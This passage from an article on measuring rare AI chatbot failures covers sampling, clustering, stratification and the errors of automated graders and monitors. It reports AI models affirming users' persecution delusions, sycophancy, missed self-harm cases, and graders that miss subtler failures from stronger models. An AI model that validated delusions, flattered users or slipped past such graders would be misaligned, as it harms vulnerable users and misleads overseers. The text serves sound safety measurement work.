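Here n̄ is the average number of messages per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. Dividing the number of messages by the design effect gives the number of independent messages that would be equally informative. With ten messages per person and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 10,000 messages are as informative as about 2,700 independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would be equivalent to 1,000, one for each person.

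*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that works directly from the results, by adding up how far scores within each cluster deviate together from the average. For rare failures, it simplifies to the square of the total number of failures, divided by the sum of the squares of the number of failures each person received. The result is approximately the number of independent failures that would carry the same information.

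In the hypothetical week described earlier, 40 people got 100 bad replies. If half of them got two each and half got three, those 100 failures provide about as much information as 38 independent ones. A single very long conversation can greatly reduce that number. If one person got 22 bad replies and the other 39 got two each, the 100 failures provide only about as much information as 16 independent ones.

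The same clustering would weaken the evidence for a 65% reduction. In that week, affected people got an average of 2.5 bad replies each before the update and 1.25 after it. If 40 failures before and 14 after were clustered to the same degree and spread evenly among the people affected, they would provide about as much evidence as 16 and 11 independent failures. The interval for the reduction would widen from 36–81% to 25–84%.

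How much the correlation between a person's messages matters depends on the sampling. Someone who picks single messages at random from a billion will seldom draw the same person twice and can mostly ignore the problem. It becomes serious when a sample includes whole conversations or everything a person wrote in a week. It also arises when a company assigns each user to the old or new model, since all of a user's messages then go to the same model. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues for the point that the need to adjust for clusters depends on how researchers draw the sample and assign the treatment, not on correlation alone.

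A practical solution is to resample users instead of messages. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters in this way. For an assistant, the analyst would randomly draw as many users as the original sample had, allowing repeats, and recalculate the failure rate from all their messages. Repeating this thousands of times gives a spread of rates, from which the analyst reads off the interval. The interval is still unreliable when only a few users had any failures, because every resample draws on the same few cases.

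### Sampling where failures are likely

The interval around an estimated reduction in failures is practically the same whether 40 failures come from 800,000 random messages or from 400 sensitive ones, one in ten of which gets a bad reply. Reading the 400 sensitive messages takes about a day of work, but it is hard to find them without reading all 800,000.

Companies can do this with a filter, such as a classifier that flags messages with possible signs of distress. Suppose a filter flags 1% of traffic, and this 1% contains 90% of the failures. The true rate is still 5 per 100,000. Someone labels 5,000 randomly chosen messages from the flagged part and 5,000 from the rest. This is stratified sampling, which means dividing the traffic into parts, or strata, sampling each one separately, and weighting the results by the size of each part.

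About 0.45% of flagged messages get a bad reply, so labeling 5,000 of them should find about 22 failures. A random sample would need nearly half a million messages to find as many. The filter catches 4.5 failures per 100,000 messages of traffic, so finding 40 requires running it on about 890,000 messages, but people need to label only the roughly 8,900 it flags.

In the rest of the traffic, only about 1 message in 200,000 gets a bad reply. The 5,000 labels from this part will find no failures 97.5% of the time. The weighted estimate is then

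*0.01 × 22/5,000 + 0.99 × 0/5,000 = 4.4 per 100,000*

which is close to the truth. The flagged part alone contributes between 2.9 and 6.7 per 100,000, according to the Wilson interval. But the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 3/5,000, or 0.06%, in the unflagged part. That is twelve times the true rate for all traffic.

If the company publishes only the first interval, it assumes that the filter misses almost nothing, which the sample can't confirm. Even if the unflagged part contained 10 failures per 100,000 messages, making the true total about three times the estimate, the 5,000 labeled messages from it would contain no failures about 60% of the time.

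The weights also make the estimate unstable. Each label from the unflagged part represents so much traffic that finding a single failure there would raise the estimate from 4.4 to 24 per 100,000. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates would average out to the true rate over many repetitions, but nearly all of them would be slightly too low and a few would be far too high. Under the assumptions above, more than nine tenths of the estimate's variance comes from the unflagged part, which holds only a tenth of the failures.

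A simple random sample of 10,000 messages would usually contain no failures, in which case the upper bound on the failure rate would be 30 per 100,000. This bound is tighter than the one the stratified sample gives for the unflagged part alone, because all 10,000 labels contribute to it. Stratification is far better for measuring the failures that the filter catches, but it leaves fewer labels for finding the failures that the filter misses.

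Neyman allocation, the textbook method, assigns labels in proportion to each part's size multiplied by its standard deviation. Here that means about 2,300 labels for the flagged part and 7,700 for the rest, which is probably the opposite of what most people would expect. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider this allocation generally infeasible because estimating the standard deviations well itself takes many labels. They instead allocate labels in proportion to size alone, and within each part they favour the cases most likely to be errors. In most of their tests this beat random sampling, sometimes by a lot. But on one medical dataset, choosing cases by a poorly matched score alone did slightly worse than choosing at random.

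Pinterest samples content using a risk score instead of a single yes-or-no filter. In the system that Dobi and colleagues describe, content with more views and a higher score is more likely to be selected, and each selected item then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. An item ten times as likely to be selected counts a tenth as much. They also add a small constant to every score, so that even content that looks harmless has some chance of selection. Without the constant, violations that the score missed altogether would never be sampled, and reweighting could not correct for their absence.

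With the same number of labels, Pinterest found 6 to 11 times as many violations as when it sampled by views alone. Its typical configurations use 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day and can detect week-to-week changes of about 5% to 6.5%. Favoring high-scoring items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, choosing items in proportion to their risk score made the interval 46% narrower, but using the fourth power of the score made it almost three times as wide again, because a few low-scoring items then carried very large weights. Dobi and colleagues advise tracking both the number of violations found and the effective sample size, since either can be too low while the other is adequate.

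Estimating what a filter misses takes many labels in content moderation too. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, examined an EU law that requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. They argue that platforms should report recall, the share of violations caught, but that estimating it from random samples could take enough labels to be a disproportionate burden. Their remedy is also stratified sampling. In the example above, showing that the unflagged part adds no more than 1 failure per 100,000 messages would take about 300,000 labels with no failures found.

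Failures that the filter misses can also distort estimates of the percentage reduction. If an update cuts flagged failures by 65% and leaves the others unchanged, the overall reduction is 65% multiplied by the share of failures that the filter originally caught. That is 58.5% if the filter caught 90% of failures, but 32.5% if it caught half. The flagged samples could contain the same numbers of failures in both cases, so the overall reduction can't be calculated from them alone.

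## Counting failures in live traffic

In *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study published in January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues combined a filter with an automated grader to look for conversations in which Claude might distort a person's beliefs, take over their moral judgments or make their decisions for them. They call this disempowerment potential. Its worst forms overlap with the failures that OpenAI tries to count. In some conversations, for example, Claude agreed that technical glitches and coincidences proved that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting the user.

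The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from consumer traffic on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. They first used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, to remove attempts to misuse Claude and clearly irrelevant conversations, such as debugging sessions and factual questions. They instructed it to keep anything doubtful, and 110,233 conversations (7.35%) remained.

Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three of the scales cover distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions. The other four cover circumstances that might make these distortions more likely, such as vulnerability or attachment to the AI. Where the potential for distortion was at least moderate, Opus also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude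 had drafted.

No researcher read the conversations. The study used Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a system in which AI models analyse private conversations and people see only the overall patterns. Opus described the relevant behaviour in each conversation, an algorithm grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone.

Anthropic published these approximate rates, as shares of all conversations:

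| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. Opus found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%), or about 720 conversations, a tenth of those with at least moderate potential. Sharma and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher, because people who come to regret following Claude's advice seldom return to the same conversation to say so.

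Anthropic's figure resembles OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence. OpenAI counted weekly users with signs of psychosis or mania, while Anthropic counted conversations, and only those in which Claude's replies contributed to the problem. Anthropic's "severe" category also includes fabricated information and confident claims about what somebody else secretly feels.

### How accurate the ratings are

With 1.5 million conversations, chance in the sampling hardly matters. The larger uncertainty is whether the two models sorted the conversations correctly.

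Sharma and colleagues tested the filter on 5,000 conversations that users had shared with Anthropic by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. It removed 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale. If it also removed 12% of the severe cases in ordinary traffic, correcting for them would raise the rate of severe reality distortion potential only from 0.076% to about 0.086%. However, Opus supplied the reference answers, so this test can't reveal cases that both it and the filter miss. The filter also let through 22% of the shared conversations but only 7% of ordinary traffic, so it may miss a different share of the cases in ordinary traffic.

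The test of Opus was much smaller. One person rated 50 English conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. The sample deliberately included extra conversations that an earlier classifier had marked as severe. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time.

Agreement within one level is easy to reach on a four-level scale. Someone who rated every conversation "moderate" without reading it would be within one level whenever the right answer was mild, moderate or severe. Rating a moderate case as severe also counts as agreement, although this is the error that matters most for a severe-only rate. Moderate reality distortion potential is about five times as common as severe. If about 6,100 conversations were truly moderate and Opus rated a tenth of them as severe, that would add about 600 false cases, more than half of the published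 total, even with perfect agreement within one level.

The severe ratings also make up only about 1% of the conversations that passed the filter. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of them as severe, its mistakes alone could account for all the severe ratings. A test on 50 conversations can't rule this out, since even 50 correct answers would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%.

Opus was probably not that inaccurate. The summaries of severe cases describe detailed and recognisable failures, which would be odd if most of the ratings were mistakes. But the summaries also show that Opus, which was supposed to flag users who treated Claude as an authority over them, flagged users who demanded that Claude call them "Master". This was a common pattern among the 539 flagged conversations.

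The figure for actual reality distortion has a narrow interval but even less validation. The researchers adjusted the instructions until Opus's labels matched their own on a handful of known examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many of them in the larger dataset, which is reasonable but doesn't give an error rate. They also warn against treating any of their rates as precise. The study is good evidence that severe reality distortion potential occurs in something like one conversation in a thousand, but it would be much weaker evidence that the rate had fallen by, say, 20%.

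### When clinicians read the conversations

Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from checking the flagged conversations. In a smaller study of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, clinicians read some of the conversations that had been flagged. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 randomly sampled conversations in *Beyond Simulations*, half from September 2025 and half from December. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. A conversation counted as a failure when the user showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and Ash offered no crisis resources, such as a hotline.

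A language model flagged 800 conversations. Ash's separate safety classifier had already caught 456 of these, and clinicians reviewed the other 344. They confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80 of those. Ash had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80. The three failures all involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%. But the 800 include 264 conversations in which clinicians found no sign of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so Ash could not have failed in them. The same three failures are 3.75% of the 80 confirmed cases and 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations.

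The language model could have missed some cases, so clinicians also read 600 random conversations without seeing its classifications. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, no more than about 0.5% of all conversations contain a failure. But only about 1% of conversations were sensitive, and six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of almost 40% among those conversations.

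All three failures came from September, but that isn't evidence that Ash improved, since chance alone would put all three in the same month a quarter of the time.

Reading real conversations can also reveal dangers that a test designer would be unlikely to think of. One Ash user had a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for how strong the urge was. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not flag the messages.

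### A rising trend in feedback data

A company can detect a change in live traffic only if it has data from at least two periods. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues measured the longer trend using conversations that users had rated with the thumbs buttons. They classified 563,612 of these, from October 2024 to November 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the period, particularly after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

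Anthropic's summary states that "the rate of potentially disempowering conversations is increasing over time", but the evidence covers only conversations that people chose to rate. Anthropic used the same grader and instructions for every month, which rules out a change of definition but not a change in who rated conversations or why.

Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 500 are about coding and 20 have disempowerment potential. If the model gets better at coding and people report fewer bugs, the number of rated coding conversations might fall to 250. The 20 conversations would then rise from 2% to 2.7% of the total, even though their number hasn't changed.

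Software became a smaller part of the rated conversations, so Sharma and colleagues looked separately at the six topics with the highest rates of disempowerment potential. The rates rose within those topics too, so the shift between topics can't fully explain the increase. But people may also have changed which conversations about health or relationships they rated. The share of positive ratings rose from 76% to 84% between October 2024 and October 2025. Users gave potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so if they increasingly rated good experiences, that could by itself have brought more of these conversations into the sample.

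User vulnerability also rose. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations. The new models may have contributed, but the increase was spread over several months instead of coming all at once with a release. Sharma and colleagues conclude they can't attribute the increase to any single cause.

### What else changes between two dates

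A random sample of all traffic wouldn't depend on who presses the buttons. But if a company measures failures in August, releases a new model and measures again in October, any change could be due to the different month as well as the new model.

The mix of users and conversations may have changed. Suppose that half of the sensitive messages come from long conversations, where 18% of replies fail, and half from short ones, where 2% fail. The conditional failure rate is 10%. Then a celebrity's suicide is in the news, and many people ask short questions about it. If 80% of the sensitive messages now come from short conversations, the conditional failure rate falls to 5.2%. The company could report a 48% reduction even though its model fails as often as before in each kind of conversation.

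News has an even stronger effect on counts of reported incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used a language model to search an OECD incident database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage it. It found 8 cases in 2024 and 77 in 2025. Some of that rise could be real, but chatbots had more users in 2025, and journalists paid much more attention to such cases.

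The time of year matters for similar reasons. OpenAI compared two GPT-5 versions dated 15 August and 3 October, before and after the school year starts in many countries. Anthropic's single week in mid-December might not be typical of the rest of the year.

The product around the model changes too. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on over 3 million English conversations, again without anyone reading them. In a preliminary analysis of about 400,000 other conversations, most signs of emotional use were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. If a company promotes its voice feature between two measurements, emotional conversations could become more common even if the model stays the same. Longer conversations can also raise the measured rate, because a grader that checks every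 message has more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags one message in 1,000, it would wrongly flag about 1% of ten-message conversations but nearly 10% of hundred-message ones.

Even the model's name may not identify the system that answered users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a router chooses which model answers each question and keeps learning from users' behaviour, and smaller models take over when someone reaches a usage limit. OpenAI also describes changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, for a version of GPT-4o already in use. Changes to the router, the usage limits or the system prompt could alter the failure rate without any retraining of the models that answer.

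Excluding even a few accounts can substantially change the number of failures counted. Phang and colleagues found that a few users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. In the earlier example, where one person received 22 of 100 bad replies, removing that account would cut the number of bad replies by 22%. A company might have a good reason to remove it, such as having banned the account or suspecting that a researcher was testing the model, but it has to apply the same rule to both periods being compared.

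Finally, some users may leave or change their behavior in response to the new model. When OpenAI replaced its older models with GPT-5, the backlash showed how strongly people can become attached to a particular model (Platformer, *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*). If the most attached users leave, estimates of emotional reliance will fall, even though those users may be no better off. In one group of conversations in the Claude study, people in a suicidal crisis angrily refused every suggestion to call a hotline. If a new model suggests hotlines more often, some of these people may learn to hide their intentions, and both the classifier and the grader could then miss the danger.

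These changes can also make the new model look worse than it is. A more sympathetic assistant could attract more people in crisis and send more bad replies in total, even if it handled each conversation better. Adjusting for the mix of topics, as Sharma and colleagues did, helps correct for differences that the company has recorded, but not for unrecorded ones.

### Assigning users at random

The best solution is to run both models at the same time. The company lists the eligible users, randomly assigns each one to the old or the new model, and keeps everything else the same. Both groups then have the same news, season and account rules. With enough users, the groups will also be similar in ways that nobody thought to measure. A grader that doesn't know which model wrote each reply can judge both sets.

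OpenAI has used this kind of comparison to measure sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with GPT-5's main model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI gave no starting rates or sample sizes, but seasonal changes can't easily explain the difference. The company did not say whether its later mental health estimates also came from A/B tests.

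To keep the comparison fair, the company should assign whole users instead of single messages, so that nobody moves between models in the middle of a crisis. It should analyze everyone in their original group, even if they find a way to switch back. It should also report how many people in each group left, since people who stop using the assistant can't receive more bad replies from it.

The number of assigned users who received a bad reply is a safer measure than the conditional failure rate, because the model can influence how many sensitive messages people send. A model that encourages long conversations about milder problems can lower its conditional failure rate by adding easy replies.

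If the company is also changing its router, it needs four groups, one for each combination of old or new model and old or new router. Comparing them would show what each change contributes and whether the changes work better together. With only two groups, a router that sends every sensitive conversation to a third, safer model would make the old and new models look equally good.

Even with random assignment, a two-week experiment won't capture habits that take months to form, and people who used the old model for a year may bring expectations from it. The experiment also needs a lot of users. In the running example, 100 in 100,000 users received a bad reply in a week before the update and 70 in 100,000 after it. With 40,000 users in each group, the counts would be about 40 and 28, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five. With 400,000 in each group,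 the counts would be about 400 and 280, and the 95% interval for the reduction would run from 18% to 40%.

In that larger experiment, if the new model is better, 120 more people in the old model's group would receive a bad reply that week, and some of them may be suicidal. The ethical objection is that the company would have left them with a model it believed to be worse, probably without their knowledge.

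The objection is strongest when the company already has good evidence that the update helps. Companies often lack that evidence, and the people who get a new model first may be the ones taking the risk, as GPT-5.6 Sol's worse results in simulated self-harm conversations suggest. If a company already plans to release an update gradually, choosing the order at random needn't make anyone wait longer. The company can also set a rule in advance to end the experiment as soon as one model is clearly safer.

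Asking for consent would answer part of the objection, but it makes a large experiment much harder. Phang and colleagues also ran a randomized trial, approved by an ethics board, in which 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days. The trial was large enough to study loneliness and emotional dependence, but it produced only 31,857 conversations. At the pre-update rate assumed in the running example, about eight of those would contain a bad reply to a sensitive message, far too few to compare two models.

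## Errors of automated graders and how to correct for them

Random assignment makes two groups of users comparable, but a language model usually still labels which replies are failures. A small error rate in those labels would hardly matter if half of all replies were bad, but it can hide most of a real improvement, or create the appearance of one, when only one reply in 2,000 is bad.

### False alarms

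Suppose that 0.05% of an assistant's replies are failures, an easier case than the running example because the rate is ten times higher. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity judges a million replies before an update and another million after it, and the update cuts the true failure rate by 65%.

| Per million replies | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 500 | 175 |
| Failures that the grader flags | 450 | 158 |
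| Acceptable replies that the grader flags | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All flags | 1,450 | 1,158 |

Before the update, the grader reports a failure rate of about 0.145%, almost three times the true rate, and only about 31% of its flags are real. After the update, it reports about 0.116%. The reported rate falls by only 20% although the true rate falls by 65%, because most of the original flags were false alarms, which the update did not reduce. If the grader's error rates stay constant, the apparent reduction is the true reduction multiplied by the share of the original flags that were real (65% × 31% ≈ 20%).

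Even if the assistant stopped failing altogether, it would seem to have improved by only 31%. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), a paper on estimating prevalence from imperfect tests, points out that the expected share of positive results can't fall below the false-positive rate, which is 0.1% here. At the running example's rate of 5 failures per 100,000 replies, about 4% of the flags would mark real failures, and a 65% reduction in failures would look like a 3% reduction.

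*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, gives a general rule for how selective a test must be. If 1% of cases are positive, the test must be 99 times as likely to flag a positive case as a negative one for half its flags to be correct. If 0.05% are positive, the required ratio is 1,999. The grader above has a ratio of 900 (90% divided by 0.1%), so fewer than half of its flags are correct.

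Missed failures distort a single prevalence figure much less than false positives do. A grader that misses 10% of failures understates the rate by 10% at most, while Dobi and colleagues calculate that a false-positive rate of 0.1% nearly doubles the measured rate when the true rate is also 0.1%. Pinterest therefore writes its grading prompts to minimise false positives, as long as recall stays acceptable.

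Pinterest's experts find that the false positives are mostly borderline cases and rarely harmless content, so an inflated figure still reflects something about users' experience. For an assistant, however, a drop in borderline replies can also be mistaken for a drop in failures. An update that makes replies warmer might produce fewer borderline replies without reducing the dangerous ones. If the false-positive rate fell from 0.1% to 0.05% and the number of failures stayed at 500, total flags would drop from 1,450 to 950, an apparent reduction of 34%.

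People can remove most of this error by checking a sample of the flags. Reading 300 of the 1,450 would show that about 31% are real, give or take 5 percentage points. They have to check a new sample after the update, when only 14% of the flags are real. A company that assumed 31% both times would still report a 20% reduction.

### Failures that the grader misses

Checking flagged cases can't reveal the failures the grader missed. These misses don't change the measured relative reduction if the grader misses the same share before and after. If it catches 90% of 500 failures before and 90% of 175 after, the measured reduction is still 65%. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) relies on this argument to compare rates measured with a grader that missed many cases. The argument also requires false positives to be negligible. The study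 treats a false-positive rate of up to 1.5% as negligible, which is reasonable for the roughly 11% prevalence it measured. At a prevalence of 0.05%, however, a 1.5% false-positive rate would produce 30 false alarms for every real failure.

A new model may also fail in ways that are harder for the grader to recognise. For example, the old model might have openly encouraged a user to stop eating, while the new one gives similar encouragement in careful clinical language. If the grader's sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%, it catches 250 of 500 failures instead of 450. Ignoring false positives, the measured failure rate drops by 44% even though the true rate hasn't changed. With the same fall in sensitivity, a reported reduction of 65% would correspond to a true reduction of 37%.

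Some evidence from coding suggests that better models' failures are less obvious. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared the verdicts of language-model graders with the results of software tests on 250 programming tasks. The graders accepted failed solutions more often when they came from more capable coding agents. The pattern also appeared with a second group of agents on the same tasks. Nobody knows whether it holds for conversations about suicide, but it would be a mistake to assume that it doesn't.

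### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a company knows its grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards from the reported rate to the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests. The reported rate is the sum of the failures caught and the false alarms:

*reported rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)*

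Collecting the terms that contain the prevalence gives

*reported rate = prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)*

and solving for the prevalence gives the correction:

*prevalence = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

In the example, the numerator is 0.00145 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.00045 and the denominator is 0.899, so the corrected prevalence is 0.05%. The same calculation after the update gives 0.0175%, which restores the 65% reduction.

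For this correction to work, the company has to know the specificity extremely accurately. If it believes that the specificity is 99.95% when it is really 99.9%, the corrected prevalence is 0.106%, twice the true value, and the estimated reduction is 31%. If it believes 99.85%, the corrected prevalence is slightly below zero. In both cases, the company is wrong about the number of false positives by five per 10,000 acceptable replies.

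The company can only estimate specificity from a calibration set, a collection of replies that both people and the grader have judged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Write *p* for the reported rate, θ for the corrected prevalence, *Se* and *Sp* for sensitivity and specificity, *n* for the number of replies that only the grader judged, and *m₀* and *m₁* for the numbers of acceptable and failing replies in the calibration set. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

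*√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)*

and the 95% interval is the corrected prevalence plus or minus 1.96 times that.

With a million graded replies and a calibration set of 10,000 acceptable replies and 100 failures, the interval for the example runs from zero to 0.12%. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 98% of the variance, so grading another million replies would barely narrow the interval. Narrowing it to 0.01 percentage points either side would take about 475,000 hand-labelled acceptable replies. Labelling random replies by hand, without the grader, would reach the same precision after about 190,000.

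Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which a corrected grader beats human labels alone. In this example, the grader's false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.036%. They also tested seven language models at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

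The correction works much better inside sensitive conversations, where failures are common. Suppose 10% of replies there fail and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. With 500 human labels and no grader, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 7.4–12.6%. Using those 500 labels to correct the grader's verdicts on a very large sample narrows the interval to 8.7–11.3%. At that failure rate, the company no longer needs to know the grader's specificity to a hundredth of a percentage point.

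Pinterest publishes the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards and applies the correction once the false-positive rate exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured rate. The estimate in the example would need correcting under that rule, since false positives make up 69% of the cases the grader flags. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, reports the uncorrected estimate as a main result and the corrected one as a check on how much grader errors matter. Reporting both seems a sensible compromise when the error rates come from a small pilot.

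### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. It uses the grader on a large sample, has people label a small random sample that the grader has also judged, and adjusts the first result by the average difference in the second:

*estimate = grader's rate in the large sample + (human rate − grader's rate in the labelled sample)*

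A grader might flag 9.9% of 20,000 sensitive replies. In a labelled sample of 500, it flags 48 replies, while people find 52 failures. Adding the difference, 4/500 or 0.8 percentage points, to 9.9% gives a corrected estimate of 10.7%. This method is unbiased however bad the grader is, though a worse grader makes the estimate less precise.

A refinement called PPI++ weights the grader's contribution to the estimate. It takes the grader's rate in the large sample minus its rate in the labelled sample, multiplies that difference by a weight, and adds the result to the human rate in the labelled sample. The analyst picks the weight that minimises the estimate's variance. If the grader is useless, the best weight is zero, and the estimate uses only the human labels.

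*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples even the basic method has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect. In the paper's simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of the basic method. With graders that were right only 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. The paper also estimates how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, using about 40 to 50 human labels for each comparison. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average, while the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which made them nearly uninformative. Without correction, the intervals were narrow but in several comparisons never contained the true value.

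These results are for common outcomes; Chen and colleagues simulated prevalences between 10% and 90%. At a prevalence of 0.05%, with the grader from the example, basic prediction-powered inference has about twice the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone, because the grader's false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. PPI++ with the ideal weight would need about 28% fewer human labels, but the analyst has to estimate that weight from data with hardly any failures. A random sample of 500 replies would contain no failures 78% of the time.

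More recent methods choose which replies people should label, instead of sampling them uniformly. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports "severe undercoverage" for one such method on a rare-event dataset with a limited labelling budget: its intervals missed the true value far more often than they should. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) gives intervals that stay valid even if the analyst keeps checking them and stops labelling when they are narrow enough. Its method needed 616 human labels to estimate the prevalence of misinformation in news headlines with an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 742 for the next-best method. But 55% of those headlines were misinformation, so the result is little evidence of how the method would perform on failures a thousand times rarer.

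Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimator stays unbiased when the share of failures in the calibration set differs from the share in the traffic, provided that the grader's error rate on failures is the same in both, and so is its error rate on acceptable replies. This is an advantage when failures are rare, because a company can build a calibration set with hundreds of known failures. Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample that represents the traffic, or weights that make it representative. Both methods assume that the human labels are correct, although clinicians often disagree about them.

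### One calibration set for two models

Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how common failures are, so they can be measured once on the old model's replies and reused for the new model, provided the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates on both. Reusing them halves the labelling, but a claimed reduction then depends heavily on this assumption, because any change in the grader's errors would look like a change in the model.

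The correction can make a false improvement look larger. In the earlier case, the true failure rate stayed at 0.05% while the grader's sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%. The uncorrected rate, which includes false alarms, falls from 0.145% to 0.125%, an apparent improvement of 14%. Correcting both rates with the old model's calibration removes the false alarms but still assumes 90% sensitivity, so the estimated prevalence falls from 0.05% to 0.028%. The company would then report a 44% reduction, with more confidence than before.

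Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the bias from a shared calibration set grows in proportion to 1/J, where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. Fiedler compared two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. One grader's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points below Qwen, and correcting them with a shared calibration set put it 33 points below, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. The grader was much better at judging Qwen's answers (J of 0.38) than Gemma's (0.09).

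Checking J would have revealed the problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the two models were practically tied and the difference in J could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind in mathematics, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model did better there. In biology it got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when these look bad.

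These are weak graders and unrelated models, but Li found similar problems when comparing successive versions of one product, which should be more alike. Across 20 pairs of versions of a coding agent, reusing the old version's calibration raised the typical error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Some of that increase is probably noise, since the correction magnifies any uncertainty in the calibration. But all three graders also made different errors depending on which agent wrote the code, even when the task and outcome were the same. In a separate test on customer service, a grader reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that had no effect on the result.

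Li recommends labelling current replies from both versions on the same tasks. The grader's verdicts then add little. With 80 labelled tasks, they narrowed the interval by only 5%. Two versions succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so to help, the grader has to be right about the few on which they differ.

To support a claim like OpenAI's 65% reduction, the company would need human labels for both the August and October replies, including a sample of replies that the grader passed. If people check only the flagged replies, a drop in the grader's sensitivity will look like an improvement in the model's safety.

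### When the grader itself changes

Companies also replace their graders. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a system that used a language model to score proposals and select the top 30%. When Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, with the instructions unchanged, 59% of the selection changed. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in models that mark essays. All five changed how severely the model marked, some making it harsher and others more lenient, even among models from the same company.

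*Who Drifted* (2026) develops one safeguard, in which the company regularly regrades a fixed set of human-labeled replies. The replies never change, so if the scores do, the grader must have changed. But Li points out that because the set is fixed, this method can't detect when a stable grader starts to misjudge a new model's replies. Pinterest keeps its grader on a fixed version where possible and sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, which also covers new content.

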